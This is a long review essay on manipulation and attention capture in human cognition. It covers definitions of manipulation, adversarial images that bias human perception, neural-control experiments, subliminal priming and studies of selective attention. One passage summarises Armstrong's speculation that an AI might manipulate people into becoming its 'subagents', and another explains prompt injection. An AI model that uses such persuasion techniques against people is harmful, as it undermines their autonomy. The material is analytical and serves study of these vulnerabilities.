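# Manipulation and attention control as vulnerabilities in human cognition

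## What manipulation is, and what it would mean to take over a mind

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that lies somewhere between reasoning with them and forcing them. Guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and exaggeration are familiar forms, and calling something manipulation usually implies blame. Attention control is a narrower subject, the steering of what a person notices and for how long, which may or may not change what the person goes on to believe or do. Both raise the question of how far an outsider can exploit the ordinary workings of human perception, attention and judgement.

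Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King wrote one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation in 1986, in a book on informed consent in medicine. The subject mattered there because a patient who agrees under manipulation may not have validly agreed. Much of the interest has since turned to advertising, political campaigns, online platforms and "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting the healthier food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, is the usual starting point. Whether a technique is manipulative is a separate question from whether it works. Noggle thinks popular accounts of hypnosis and subliminal advertising almost certainly exaggerate their power wildly. He also cites Michael Phillips, who argued in 1997 from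 a large body of empirical evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its influence.

### Informing, deceiving, threatening

Suppose a dealer wants a customer to buy a used car. He can use rational persuasion, giving her reasons she can inspect and reject, such as the service record and the fact that the car costs less to run than the one she drives now. He can instead wind back the odometer, or invent a rival buyer who is due at noon. She still weighs price against quality, but with false information he has planted, and most people would call this manipulation. Or he can coerce her by threatening to hurt her unless she signs. She then understands what is happening, and signs because he has left her no acceptable alternative.

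Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use a similar case, in which a dealership manager wants her sales staff to stay late. She can argue that longer hours will earn them more commission because summer shoppers come in the evening, or she can offer overtime pay or threaten their jobs. The argument changes how the staff understand their options, while the pay and the threat change the options themselves. Susser and colleagues still class the overtime pay as persuasion, since the staff can turn it down. The point at which a threat becomes coercive depends partly on circumstances, because dismissal is a lesser threat to someone with another job waiting. Susser and colleagues also observe that coerced people keep their ability to make decisions and can explain afterwards why they acted as they did, whereas people who feel manipulated often cannot explain this.

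Susser and colleagues use the word "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. Researchers who measure persuasion generally use it for any attempt to change beliefs or choices by communication, whether honest or manipulative, and it has that wider sense here.

### What makes influence manipulative

The false odometer is an easy case. Flattery, sulking and hurry are harder, and philosophers have proposed several definitions to sort them.

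According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Taken strictly, "bypass" applies to hardly anything in ordinary life. A subliminal "Drink Coke" message would bypass reason completely if it worked as legend has it, but a daughter who cancels a trip because her father makes her feel guilty has still deliberated about it. If "bypass" covers every non-rational influence, the definition includes far too much. A man who dresses up for a first date wants to make an impression, and few would call this manipulation, even though one evening's clothes are poor evidence of what he is like from day to day.

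Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is closer to trickery. Beliefs ought to be true, emotions ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what is relevant to the choice at hand. A manipulator tries to make the target's states fall short of these norms. On this account, a car dealer who talks about the leather seats until the customer forgets the rust has manipulated her, even if he has told no lie. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* with the case of a husband, a terrible cook, who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. His threat makes refusing worse for her, but she may believe nothing false and feel nothing out of place.

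Some writers count pressure as manipulation when it is stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug because they feel intimidated. Most of these writers claim only that non-coercive pressure is one form of manipulation. A dealer who winds back a car's odometer, for example, manipulates the buyer without applying any pressure.

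Susser and colleagues instead define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. The target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, answers with Gorin's counterexample of manipulation that isn't hidden. A recovering alcoholic is competing with a coworker for a promotion. The coworker drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, all without hiding what he is after, until she gives in during a bad week.

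Klenk's second objection involves a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think of her in that car. If she sees through him, the hidden-influence view implies that he didn't manipulate her, so whether he manipulated her depends on how alert she was. A fair reply is that perhaps "manipulate", like "convince", applies only when the attempt succeeds, and the salesman merely tried and failed. But this doesn't explain the case of the drinking colleague, whose open influence succeeded. If manipulation can work even when its target sees it, teaching people to recognise a technique may not be enough to protect them from it.

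In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) proposes the indifference view. On this view, a manipulator wants a person to do, think or feel something and chooses a method for its effect, without regard to whether it shows her any reasons she may have for doing it. The view covers a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they happen to win votes. It also covers a recommendation algorithm that picks videos to keep people watching, since it requires no bad intention, only a function unrelated to giving reasons.

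The problem with Klenk's definition is its breadth. Parents often use whatever method gets a small child into a coat, and Klenk accepts that this is manipulation. He also accepts that coercion may be a form of manipulation, in which case a dealer who threatens and a dealer who deceives would both count as manipulators. He replies that manipulation, as he uses the word, is not wrong by definition. He acknowledges a further limit that matters more for the study of human weakness, which is that the definition describes what the manipulator does but not what happens to the target. For example, voters who accept a sound argument have shown no vulnerability, even if the politician's motives make him a manipulator under the definition.

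No account of manipulation is generally accepted. In his latest, from 2025, Noggle treats both trickery and pressure as ways of inducing a mistake, which in the case of pressure is acting against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and sees only greater or lesser resemblance to clear cases. A looser definition, based on one Joel Rudinow offered in 1978, is enough here. Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, hidden means or pressure on a weakness, and not by giving the person good reasons. This definition doesn't explain what those methods have in common, but it covers the odometer, the husband's lunch and the colleague's drinks, and excludes the honest sale and the threat that would move anybody.

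### Three grades of "hacking"

Writers on technology often make the stronger claim that someone can "hack" a mind. Ginis and Klein, in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, apply the word to clickbait, scams and dark patterns (interface designs that steer users against their own interests). They compare these to guessing a password by trying one combination after another. The word is too broad, since it covers both getting someone to waste a click and taking over their will.

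*Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017) distinguishes three meanings of hacking a person. The mildest is getting someone to perform a specific action by convincing, tricking or forcing them. A deeper kind changes their values, so that they prefer different outcomes. The most extreme overwhelms their independence and leaves them a weak "subagent", in effect an extension of the agent that controls them. Armstrong was writing about what an AI might do, but the distinctions apply to any agent that influences people.

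The grades measure how deep an effect goes, regardless of the method used. An honest dealer who sells a car has achieved a specific action, just as a dishonest one has. Showing that the dealer had changed the customer's values would require evidence that she later chose differently in other matters, when he was no longer involved. Showing that he had ended her independence would require evidence that she did what he wanted on almost any subject, even against her interests, and could not take back control.

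A large loss does not prove deep control either. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after an employee joined a video conference where, according to Ginis and Klein, every other participant was an AI-generated fake. Nothing in their account suggests that the fraudsters changed what the employee wanted, and this kind of deception works best on someone who still wants to do the job properly.

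Philosophers mostly use invented cases to illustrate the deeper grades. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses a thought experiment in which psychologists erase Sally's values while she sleeps and replace them with a killer's. She wakes up wanting to murder her neighbour, is surprised at herself, reflects, and finds that the wish fits her values entirely. She then works out a plan on her own. Her values have changed completely, but nobody is directing her from moment to moment, which is the difference between Armstrong's second grade and his third. *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* uses the example of the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who has lived his whole life according to a plan made by others, who also shaped his environment and character. Even this much control has not ended his independence, since he is appalled when he finds out and immediately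 tries to escape.

In the discussion under his post, Armstrong gave a rough test for when persuasion becomes dangerous. If an AI could convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, those conditions do not constrain it, and the process is unlikely to favor true beliefs over false ones. A study in which a message changes some people's minds on one topic does not come close to meeting this test. Armstrong also suggested that an AI might achieve through quiet conversation what humans achieve only by harsher means, such as weeks of repetition without sleep, but he offered no evidence for this conjecture.

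### Instructions and data

Computer security offers a more exact version of the metaphor. Engineers try to keep the instruction channel, through which a system receives commands, separate from the data channel, through which it receives material to work on. A shop's database, for example, should treat whatever a customer types into the "name" box as a name. If careless programming lets that text mix with the database's commands, someone can type a command instead of a name, and the database may carry it out. Prompt injection is a related, more recent fault in which text in a language model's input makes the model follow an outsider's instructions.

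A brain may not have two such channels. The dealer's claim that "this car has had one owner" and his instruction to "sign today" reach the customer through the same ears and in the same language. What she hears also alters the connections her brain uses to handle later experience. A reward, for instance, is something the brain processes, but it also changes how the brain processes what comes next. On this view, people have a single channel and are always open to injection.

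One can argue the opposite from how the customer responds to "sign today". She normally takes it as a fact about what the dealer wants and weighs it against what she wants. She does not sign just because she is told to. On this reading, everything from outside is data, and the instructions come from her own aims and habits.

Ginis and Klein raise a difficulty for both readings. Software has an intended function, so an engineer can say which inputs should not control it. Because human cognition has none, it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. The two still differ, but only in degree. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". An input resembles an instruction to the extent that it has its effect whatever the person thinks of it.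 A sudden bang that makes people jump comes close, while "Sign today" usually does not. A request that a customer grants after an hour of nagging, though she still thinks it unwise, falls in between.

### The stages of a message

A message meant to change what someone does can fail at several points, which give a natural order for examining the evidence. The customer has to sense the message, by hearing the dealer's words or seeing his sign. She has to pay attention to it despite everything else on the forecourt. She has to understand it, which requires some idea of what an odometer reading implies. She may then check it by asking whether the dealer is honest and whether the claim fits what she already knows; psychologists call the processes involved epistemic vigilance. She may also stop, by walking off or declining to think about the matter further, which in a computer would count as halting.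 Finally, she may believe every word and still not buy the car.

Filtering means keeping an input from further processing or rejecting it after a check, so it happens both at attention and at checking. The losses can add up quickly. For example, if a message had an independent 50% chance of surviving each of the six stages, about one message in sixty-four would lead to an act.

Real messages don't pass through these stages so neatly. People jump at a bang before they have understood anything, and a wary customer starts checking a sentence before the dealer has finished it and can stop checking at any point. Psychologists also disagree about whether understanding a claim already involves briefly believing it. The stages are still useful because different techniques act at different points. A flashing sign acts on attention. The false odometer gets past the customer's checks by corrupting the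 evidence, while the invented buyer at noon hurries her into giving them up too early. The husband's threat over lunch changes only what his wife does, without affecting her understanding or judgement.

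## Images, sounds and sentences that act before reflection

A sudden bang makes people jump, but a manipulator usually wants more than that. How much can a picture, a noise or a string of words do to someone who has neither believed it nor agreed to anything? In fiction the effects can be extreme, and several laboratory results since 2018 look, at first sight, like small steps towards them.

### An image the brain cannot process

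In 1988 the British science fiction writer David Langford published "Blit", a short story about pictures that kill the people who look at them. Terrorists stencil the pictures on walls, wearing goggles that distort their own view. Langford's *comp.basilisk FAQ*, a mock list of frequently asked questions published in *Nature* in December 1999, explains the imaginary science. The pictures' fictional inventor treats the mind as a formal computing system that certain thoughts can crash because it is incapable of thinking them. A picture presents such a thought in visual form, and the optic nerves take it in automatically. The pictures are called basilisks after the mythical reptile with the deadly gaze.

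In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford says the idea came from reading about the failings of pattern-recognition software and from Douglas Hofstadter's account of Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with checkable rules and enough arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The SF Encyclopedia identifies the same use of Gödel's theorem in a 1978 story by Christopher Cherniak, in which a riddle puts people into a coma and a character tentatively describes the riddle as a Gödel sentence for the human mind.

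The borrowing from mathematics is loose, because an unprovable statement does no damage to arithmetic. Mathematicians cannot derive it from the rules they started with. Likewise, a person who meets a thought too hard to think usually fails to think it. Langford knew this. He writes that his ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility", and he hopes that such images are impossible.

### Flashing lights

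On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon Pokémon in which the screen flashed red and blue about twelve times a second for several seconds. Nearly 700 people, most of them children, went to hospital, some with convulsions. Many had never had a seizure before.

Flicker alone can trigger a seizure in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Flashes at certain rates make large groups of cells in the visual cortex fire in sync, and this activity can spread and become a seizure. This can happen whether or not the viewer understands or believes what is on the screen. Guidelines for broadcasters and web designers now commonly limit flashes to three a second.

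The broadcast is the closest documented case to Langford's image, but it differs from the story in two ways. Millions of people watched the episode and only a small minority fell ill, so the effect depended on a susceptibility that most brains lack. The broadcast also did not steer viewers toward any particular action. A seizure incapacitates a person, which does not help a manipulator who wants a customer to sign a contract.

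### Could a picture give orders?

A more ambitious version of the basilisk would make its viewer do something, perhaps including showing the picture to others. One argument for taking this seriously starts with how much data the eyes send the brain, which by one rough estimate is about a megabyte a second. A minute of watching would then deliver about sixty megabytes, more than many computer programs take up. Brains are also programmable in a sense, because a programmer can work out in her head, step by step, what a piece of code will do. Artificial neural networks have inputs that make them fail badly, and advertisers already influence people slightly with pictures. On this argument, a sufficiently powerful searcher could find a sequence of images that pushes neurons into a new pattern of behaviour and keeps them there.

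The eight million bits are only an upper limit on what an attacker could send. People's deliberate choices, such as which word to type next, carry far less information, around ten bits a second by one estimate. Sceptics add that vision seems to influence action mainly through recognition. A walker sees a snake and steps back, and "that is a snake" is a very short message however much detail the eye took in. Similarly, a poster of a cold drink works much as a real cold drink on the table would. For a picture to control behaviour directly, a pattern like the one on the snake's skin would have to act on the walker's movements without the walker first recognising a snake. This would be an attack on the instruction channel, if the brain has one.

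People also differ, and the same person sees a picture from different angles and in different moods, so an image tuned to the quirks of one brain should fail on another. An attacker could look for images that work on everybody, but these would have to use features that everybody's vision relies on. Such features tend to mean something to the viewer, so the attacker would again be relying on recognition.

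It is also hard for an image to have lasting effects, because a disturbed brain tends to drift back to its usual state. Even hypnosis wears off, although the subject cooperates. Cults keep their hold through long contact and constant adjustment to each member, which a fixed picture cannot provide. The image would have to create a change in the brain that maintained itself, and this takes far more precision than causing a passing disturbance.

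Some people cite infrasound, which is sound too low to hear, as a natural counterexample because a tone near 19 hertz reportedly produces dread. Even if it does, dread is a response people already have, perhaps one that evolved in response to caves or large predators, and a frightened person still has to decide what to do.

The replies are reasonable, but they are armchair arguments too. Vision may still have undiscovered weak points that someone with a good enough model of the visual system could find by calculation.

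### Pictures altered by a computer

Adversarial examples are the obvious tool for such a search. A program makes one by calculating how a slight change to each pixel would affect a network's classification, adjusting all the pixels slightly to push the network towards a wrong answer, and repeating. The network can then classify a picture of a school bus as an ostrich, while people still see a bus. The calculation requires the network's internal settings, which nobody has for a brain.

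Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, got around this by relying on transfer. An image that fools several networks will often fool another network the attacker has never examined, so it might also fool a person. They altered photographs to mislead ten networks at once. They put a filter in front of each network to blur the edges of the picture roughly as the human eye does, so that the alterations could not rely on detail people would miss.

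Thirty-eight people then sorted the pictures, for instance into cats and dogs. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then flashes of random patterns interrupted the brain's processing of it. The alterations were visible but too small to change how a viewer with more time would label the picture.

Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse on pictures altered to fool neural networks than on the originals. Any smudge might have that effect, so Elsayed and colleagues also tried the same alterations upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Twenty-two of the 35 did worse when the alterations were the right way up than when they were upside down, as did 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders and snakes and 23 of the 32 who sorted broccoli and cabbage.

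In the most telling test, neither of the answers people could choose was correct. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the answer the alteration was meant to produce more often than chance would predict. This bias was clear in their faster responses but not statistically significant in their slowest ones.

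People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons. The brain has many feedback connections that these networks lack, and those connections may correct the first impression when people have more time. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to other images that this kind of network can't be used to find.

Other researchers doubted that people and networks had much in common here. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had found that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this to educated guesses from colour and other surface features, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they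 controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. This dispute concerns a milder claim than Elsayed's, because a person can guess that a machine would call a patch of static a robin without seeing a robin in it.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested smaller changes to ordinary photographs, with longer viewing. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat, although neither did. People picked the copy that the program had altered towards "cat" more often than chance. The brain therefore registers small alterations even without time pressure. But people had to guess, and slightly shifting a forced guess is a very weak kind of influence.

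### Making people see a different animal

Changing the network that designs the images produced a much stronger result. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks, which learn to classify altered images correctly. Meaningless specks no longer fool such a network, and the changes that do fool it also affect how people categorize the images.

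Each picture consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the size of an alteration is the distance between the original and altered pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The greatest possible distance is about 388, and two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues focused on alterations of up to 30. An alteration of 30 typically changes each point by about 8% of the brightness range. Random noise of that size does not impair people's recognition of objects.

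In an online experiment, 119 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed. With alterations at the limit of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the program altered a picture to suggest a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result did not depend on a rushed glance. The method also worked on pictures found on the internet (55%) and on pure noise (70%).

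The numbers partly support the sceptics, even though they seem to count against them. If a computer makes small changes to a picture of a dog until most people see a bird, the picture arguably now looks like a bird. The viewers have recognised what is in front of them, and the surprise is how small the changes were. Nothing in the experiment bypassed recognition. It measured only which animal people named, so it gives no sign that they wanted, believed or did anything different afterwards.

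Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might influence an election by altering a politician's photograph to make him look less trustworthy. That is a reasonable worry about first impressions, but they did not test it, and retouching a photograph or choosing an unflattering one can already do something similar.

### Driving chosen brain cells

An experiment on monkeys comes closer to bypassing recognition. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. On the first day they showed a macaque some 10,000 photographs, twice each, and recorded the activity at about ten sites with electrodes. Overnight they fitted a neural network to the recordings and used it to alter new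 photographs, aiming to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the rest. The next day they showed the monkey the original and altered versions.

The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but they made one neural site fire an average of 514 times a second, compared with 54 to 294 times for ordinary photographs. Across three monkeys and more complicated targets, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended change at the same moment. The team also produced the MIT logo as a pattern of neural activity, building it column by column over eleven sets of pictures.

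If neurons can fire far outside their normal range while the picture looks unchanged, an image might influence a part of the brain that deals with emotion, such as the amygdala, without altering what the viewer sees. Gaziv and colleagues raise this possibility with medical uses in mind and call it speculative. But it is just as possible that the picture looks the same because later stages of the brain discard the extra activity. They did not test what the monkeys perceived or how they behaved, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

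The method is also hard to carry out in practice. The team controlled around ten recording sites in a region of roughly ten million neurons, using a model fitted to the individual animal. The model also predicted that applying any single alteration to every picture would have no net effect. Unlike Langford's terrorist, who has only a stencil, a real attacker would need to know what the viewer was about to see and work out a new alteration in time, perhaps inside a pair of augmented-reality glasses.

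### Sentences that excite the language network

Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with words in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). The language network is a set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond when people read or listen. The team scanned volunteers as they read 1,000 varied sentences and used a GPT language model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the network. They then used the model to pick new sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses, and the sentences had those effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

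How unexpected the wording was and how well formed the sentence was best explained the strength of the response. Odd sentences that the reader could still make sense of produced more activity than plain, predictable ones. The scanner was therefore measuring something close to the effort of reading. A sentence like "sign today" would probably produce little activity, though it is much more useful to a car dealer than a strange one. The study gives no reason to think that a reader whose language network is more active is any more likely to agree.

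### Words too brief to notice

Subliminal advertising is the best-known example of the claim that a stimulus can influence people's choices without their being aware of it. The legend began in 1957, when James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had raised sales in a cinema by flashing messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola too briefly for the audience to notice. He later admitted that he had hardly any data.

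The laboratory effect behind the legend of subliminal advertising is real but small. When a word flashes up for a few hundredths of a second and a pattern immediately covers it, people who cannot report the word still respond slightly faster to a related one. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams found in 1996 that this advantage disappeared if the second word came more than about a tenth of a second later, which makes the effect hard to use in advertising.

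A few experiments have found effects on actual choices. In 2006 Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed the name of a brand of iced tea at volunteers, who were then more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Later attempts to find similar effects have had mixed results. Even if the effect is real, the flash did not make people thirsty and only influenced which drink thirsty people chose a few minutes later.

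How long an effect lasts and whether it changes a choice thus vary separately across these cases. Recognition errors like those Elsayed and colleagues produced fade with a longer look. Stronger ones persist, but nobody has shown that they continue after the picture is gone. In the monkeys, the recordings covered a tenth of a second after each photograph appeared, and the next photograph followed almost at once. A seizure can leave lasting injury and is the only effect here that does serious harm without the victim's cooperation, but it does not direct the victim toward any particular action. Only the iced tea effect changed a choice that a seller would care about, and only in people who already wanted a drink.

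## How attention selects, and how it is captured

Volunteers in a laboratory look where the experimenter asks them to, but a car dealer can't count on that. His customer also hears traffic, a radio and another couple arguing about finance, and an hour later she will remember almost none of it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how far the mind processes such unattended material before losing it. If the loss happens early, many messages fail before anyone can believe or doubt them.

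### Two voices at once

The argument began with the "cocktail party problem" of how a listener follows one voice while others are talking. Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, approached it as an engineer, asking how one might build a machine to do the same. He recorded one speaker reading two passages and mixed them on a single tape, so that listeners could not use the direction or tone of the voice to tell them apart. Listeners could still separate the passages, but with great difficulty, replaying some phrases ten or twenty times. They seemed to rely on which words were likely to follow which. When Cherry built both speeches out of newspaper clichés such as "we are on the brink of ruin", listeners recognised whole clichés but took them about equally from either speech.

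The task became easy when each ear received a different message. Cherry asked people to repeat the right-ear message aloud as they heard it, a technique now called shadowing, and then asked what had been in the other ear. They knew it was speech and nearly always noticed if a woman's voice had replaced a man's, but they could not report any of the words. When the left-ear message changed from English to German, listeners said afterwards that they had assumed it was English. Some people repeated every word of the shadowed message with little idea of what it was about, so attending to a message does not guarantee understanding it.

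Donald Broadbent, a psychologist in Cambridge, turned results like these into a theory. In *The Role of Auditory Localization in Attention and Memory Span* (1954), he played three digits to one ear and, at the same time, three different digits to the other. People tended to report all the digits from one ear and then all those from the other. In a 1958 book he proposed that sounds enter a brief store together, and that a filter then picks one stream by a simple physical feature, such as its location or pitch. The brain works out the meaning of only that stream. Such a filter would save effort, because the brain could ignore a whole conversation coming from the left without analysing what was said.

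### Leaks in the filter

In a 1959 study, Neville Moray played a short list of words 35 times to the ear that listeners were told to ignore. They later recognised those words no better than words they had not heard, but about a third of listeners noticed their own name in that ear. A filter that selects only by location and pitch should treat a name like any other sound.

The following year, Anne Treisman reported another case of unattended speech getting through. While people shadowed a passage in one ear, she switched it to the other ear in mid-sentence. They often followed it for a word or two before returning to the assigned ear, and did so more often when the wording was predictable. Treisman concluded that the filter weakens the rejected message but doesn't block it. In her account, each word a person knows has a threshold, the signal strength needed to trigger it. A person's name has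 a permanently low threshold, and a sentence temporarily lowers the threshold of the words likely to come next, so even a weak signal can trigger them.

Deutsch and Deutsch (1963), in *Attention*, thought this did not go far enough. They argued that a filter able to pick out names and likely words would need to be about as complex as the perceptual system behind it, so it would save no work. They proposed that the brain analyses every message in full and then selects by importance. To show how it could do this without comparing every signal with every other, they imagined a lightweight board resting on the heads of a group of boys. The board touches only the tallest boy, so he knows he is the tallest, and if he leaves, it sinks to the next. In the same way, the most important signal sets a level, and only a signal that reaches that level goes on to memory and action.

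Treisman and Gina Geffen tested the two accounts in 1967. People shadowed one ear and tapped whenever they heard a target word in either. They tapped for 87% of the targets in the shadowed ear and 8% of those in the other, which seems to count against the idea that words in both ears are fully analyzed. The Deutsches replied that shadowing had made the shadowed ear's words more important. This reply is hard to refute, but it also makes late selection hard to test, since almost any failure to respond could be explained by a lack of importance.

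### When spare capacity spills over

Nilli Lavie suggested in the mid-1990s that both sides had been right about different tasks. In her experiments, people looked for a target letter while trying to ignore another letter off to one side. When the second letter suggested the wrong answer, it slowed them down if the display held little else, but had much less effect if they had to search among several letters. Lavie's load theory holds that perception has limited capacity but uses all of it automatically. A demanding display uses up that capacity and leaves little for distractors, but when the display is easy, the spare capacity goes to processing them.

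Lavie later found that loading memory has the opposite effect. People holding a string of digits in mind are easier to distract because they have less control left to stay on task. On this theory, a customer trying to remember three price quotes is easier to distract than one searching through dense small print.

Critics object that psychologists often identify high load only by its results. Yehoshua Tsal and Hanna Benoni also argued that extra letters may dilute a distractor's effect without using up capacity. *Attentional Capture From Inside vs. Outside the Attentional Focus* concludes that load theory needs updating to fit newer findings.

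Moray's own-name result has held up reasonably well. Röer and Cowan (2020), in *A Preregistered Replication and Extension of the Cocktail Party Phenomenon*, found that 29% of listeners noticed their name. Words that were merely unexpected in context did not attract attention in the same way. Listeners who noticed their name made more shadowing errors at about that moment, which suggests that their attention had moved. The proportion who notice their name varies a great deal. In *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem*, about half did, whether or not they had been drinking, while an earlier study it cites found that only 3% of older adults did.

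Some of the leaks may occur because the listener's attention lapses. Joel Lachter, Kenneth Forster and Eric Ruthruff argued in 2004 that attention had briefly slipped to the supposedly ignored material in many of the classic experiments, and they found no sign that people identified words when such slips were prevented. According to *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, a review of the field, attention can move within 100 to 200 milliseconds, so an experimenter can easily miss the shift. The theories therefore still differ on how much meaning gets through, but in all of them very little unattended speech remains available to think about or remember. A dealer who calls out a customer's name may make her turn her head, but he has to wait until she does to make his argument.

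### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that deliberate behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second, the figure raised earlier as an objection to pictures that give orders. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure a task in bits, Zheng and Meister calculate how many different things the person could have done in the time, allowing for some being more likely than others.

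Take a very fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, she types ten characters a second. A choice among 26 equally likely letters would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit to what the reader could already guess. Her rate is therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

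How hard the typist hits the keys isn't counted, because it doesn't change the text. Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate, because Zheng and Meister also found one in people inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second.

The senses take in far more than ten bits a second. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has six million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Attention accounts for only part of the reduction from there to ten. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and at 50 impulses a second and two bits an impulse, it could carry at most 100 million bits a second. The retina has therefore discarded more than nine-tenths of the possible signal before the brain receives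 anything.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The figure also depends on the task and the method. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, and Angle, who runs a company that makes brain implants, describes their limit as under 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. One study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits a second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to judge how predictable each word was and got 13 bits a second for conversational English. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all such estimates come from people using their ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, and count only the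 distinctions that matter to the task.

The low rate of human thought doesn't by itself protect people from manipulation. A customer's "yes" or "no" to a car is a single bit, and a dealer needs to influence only that bit. But because the customer can't weigh everything at the dealership at once, her decision depends heavily on which few things she considers. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes a driver who glances from the mirrors to the speedometer and needs a different ten bits from each. Anyone who can influence where a person looks has some say in what that person considers.

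### What a flashing sign can do

A stimulus captures attention when it draws a person's attention against or independently of their current aim. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether a conspicuous object can always do this. The main rivals then wrote a paper together, *Progress Toward Resolving the Attentional Capture Debate* (Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues, 2021), which traces the dispute to two incompatible claims from the early 1990s.

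Jan Theeuwes argued that the most conspicuous thing in view draws attention first, whatever the person intends. He asked people to find the one odd shape in a display, such as a circle among diamonds, and report the tilt of a line inside it. On some trials, one of the diamonds had a different colour. People answered more slowly on those trials, even though that diamond was never the target.

Charles Folk and Roger Remington held that a stimulus captures attention only if it matches what the person is looking for. In their experiments, people searching for something red reacted to a red cue, even though its position was unrelated to the target's, but not to a sudden white flash. They could also explain Theeuwes's result, because people searching for an odd shape may be set to notice anything odd, including an odd colour. In 1994, Bacon and Egeth varied the other shapes so that people had to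 look specifically for a circle, and the coloured distractor lost much or all of its effect.

The dispute continued because both sides could explain contrary results. Nobody could independently measure what people were set to look for, so Folk and Remington could attribute capture to an unnoticed goal. Theeuwes could explain a failure of capture by saying that attention had gone to the distractor and quickly returned.

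Nicholas Gaspelin, Steven Luck and colleagues tested this more directly by telling people which shape to find and tracking where their eyes went first. The eyes landed on an oddly coloured distractor less often than on an ordinary one. This held even for the fastest eye movements, which began after about 175 milliseconds and left little time for attention to go to the distractor and come back. When the task was instead to find any odd shape, the eyes landed on the coloured distractor more often than on an ordinary one. Gaspelin and Luck (2021), in *Progress and Remaining Issues*, defend the view that people can learn to suppress such distractors. Practice does seem to matter, since Vatterott and Vecera (2012) found that a distractor in a new colour slowed people at first but stopped doing so once they got used to it.

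In the joint paper, the rivals agree that a sudden flash or an odd colour automatically produces a signal, that this signal will capture attention if the person has no particular goal, and that the right settings can prevent capture. They still disagree about how much a person's goals can reduce the signal in advance, and Theeuwes thinks goals can't overcome the signal from a moderately or highly conspicuous object. In the commentary *The attentional capture debate* (2021), Dominique Lamy objects that the joint paper glosses over important differences. Eimer, in *Why signal suppression cannot resolve the attentional capture debate* (2021), also doubts that suppression settles the question.

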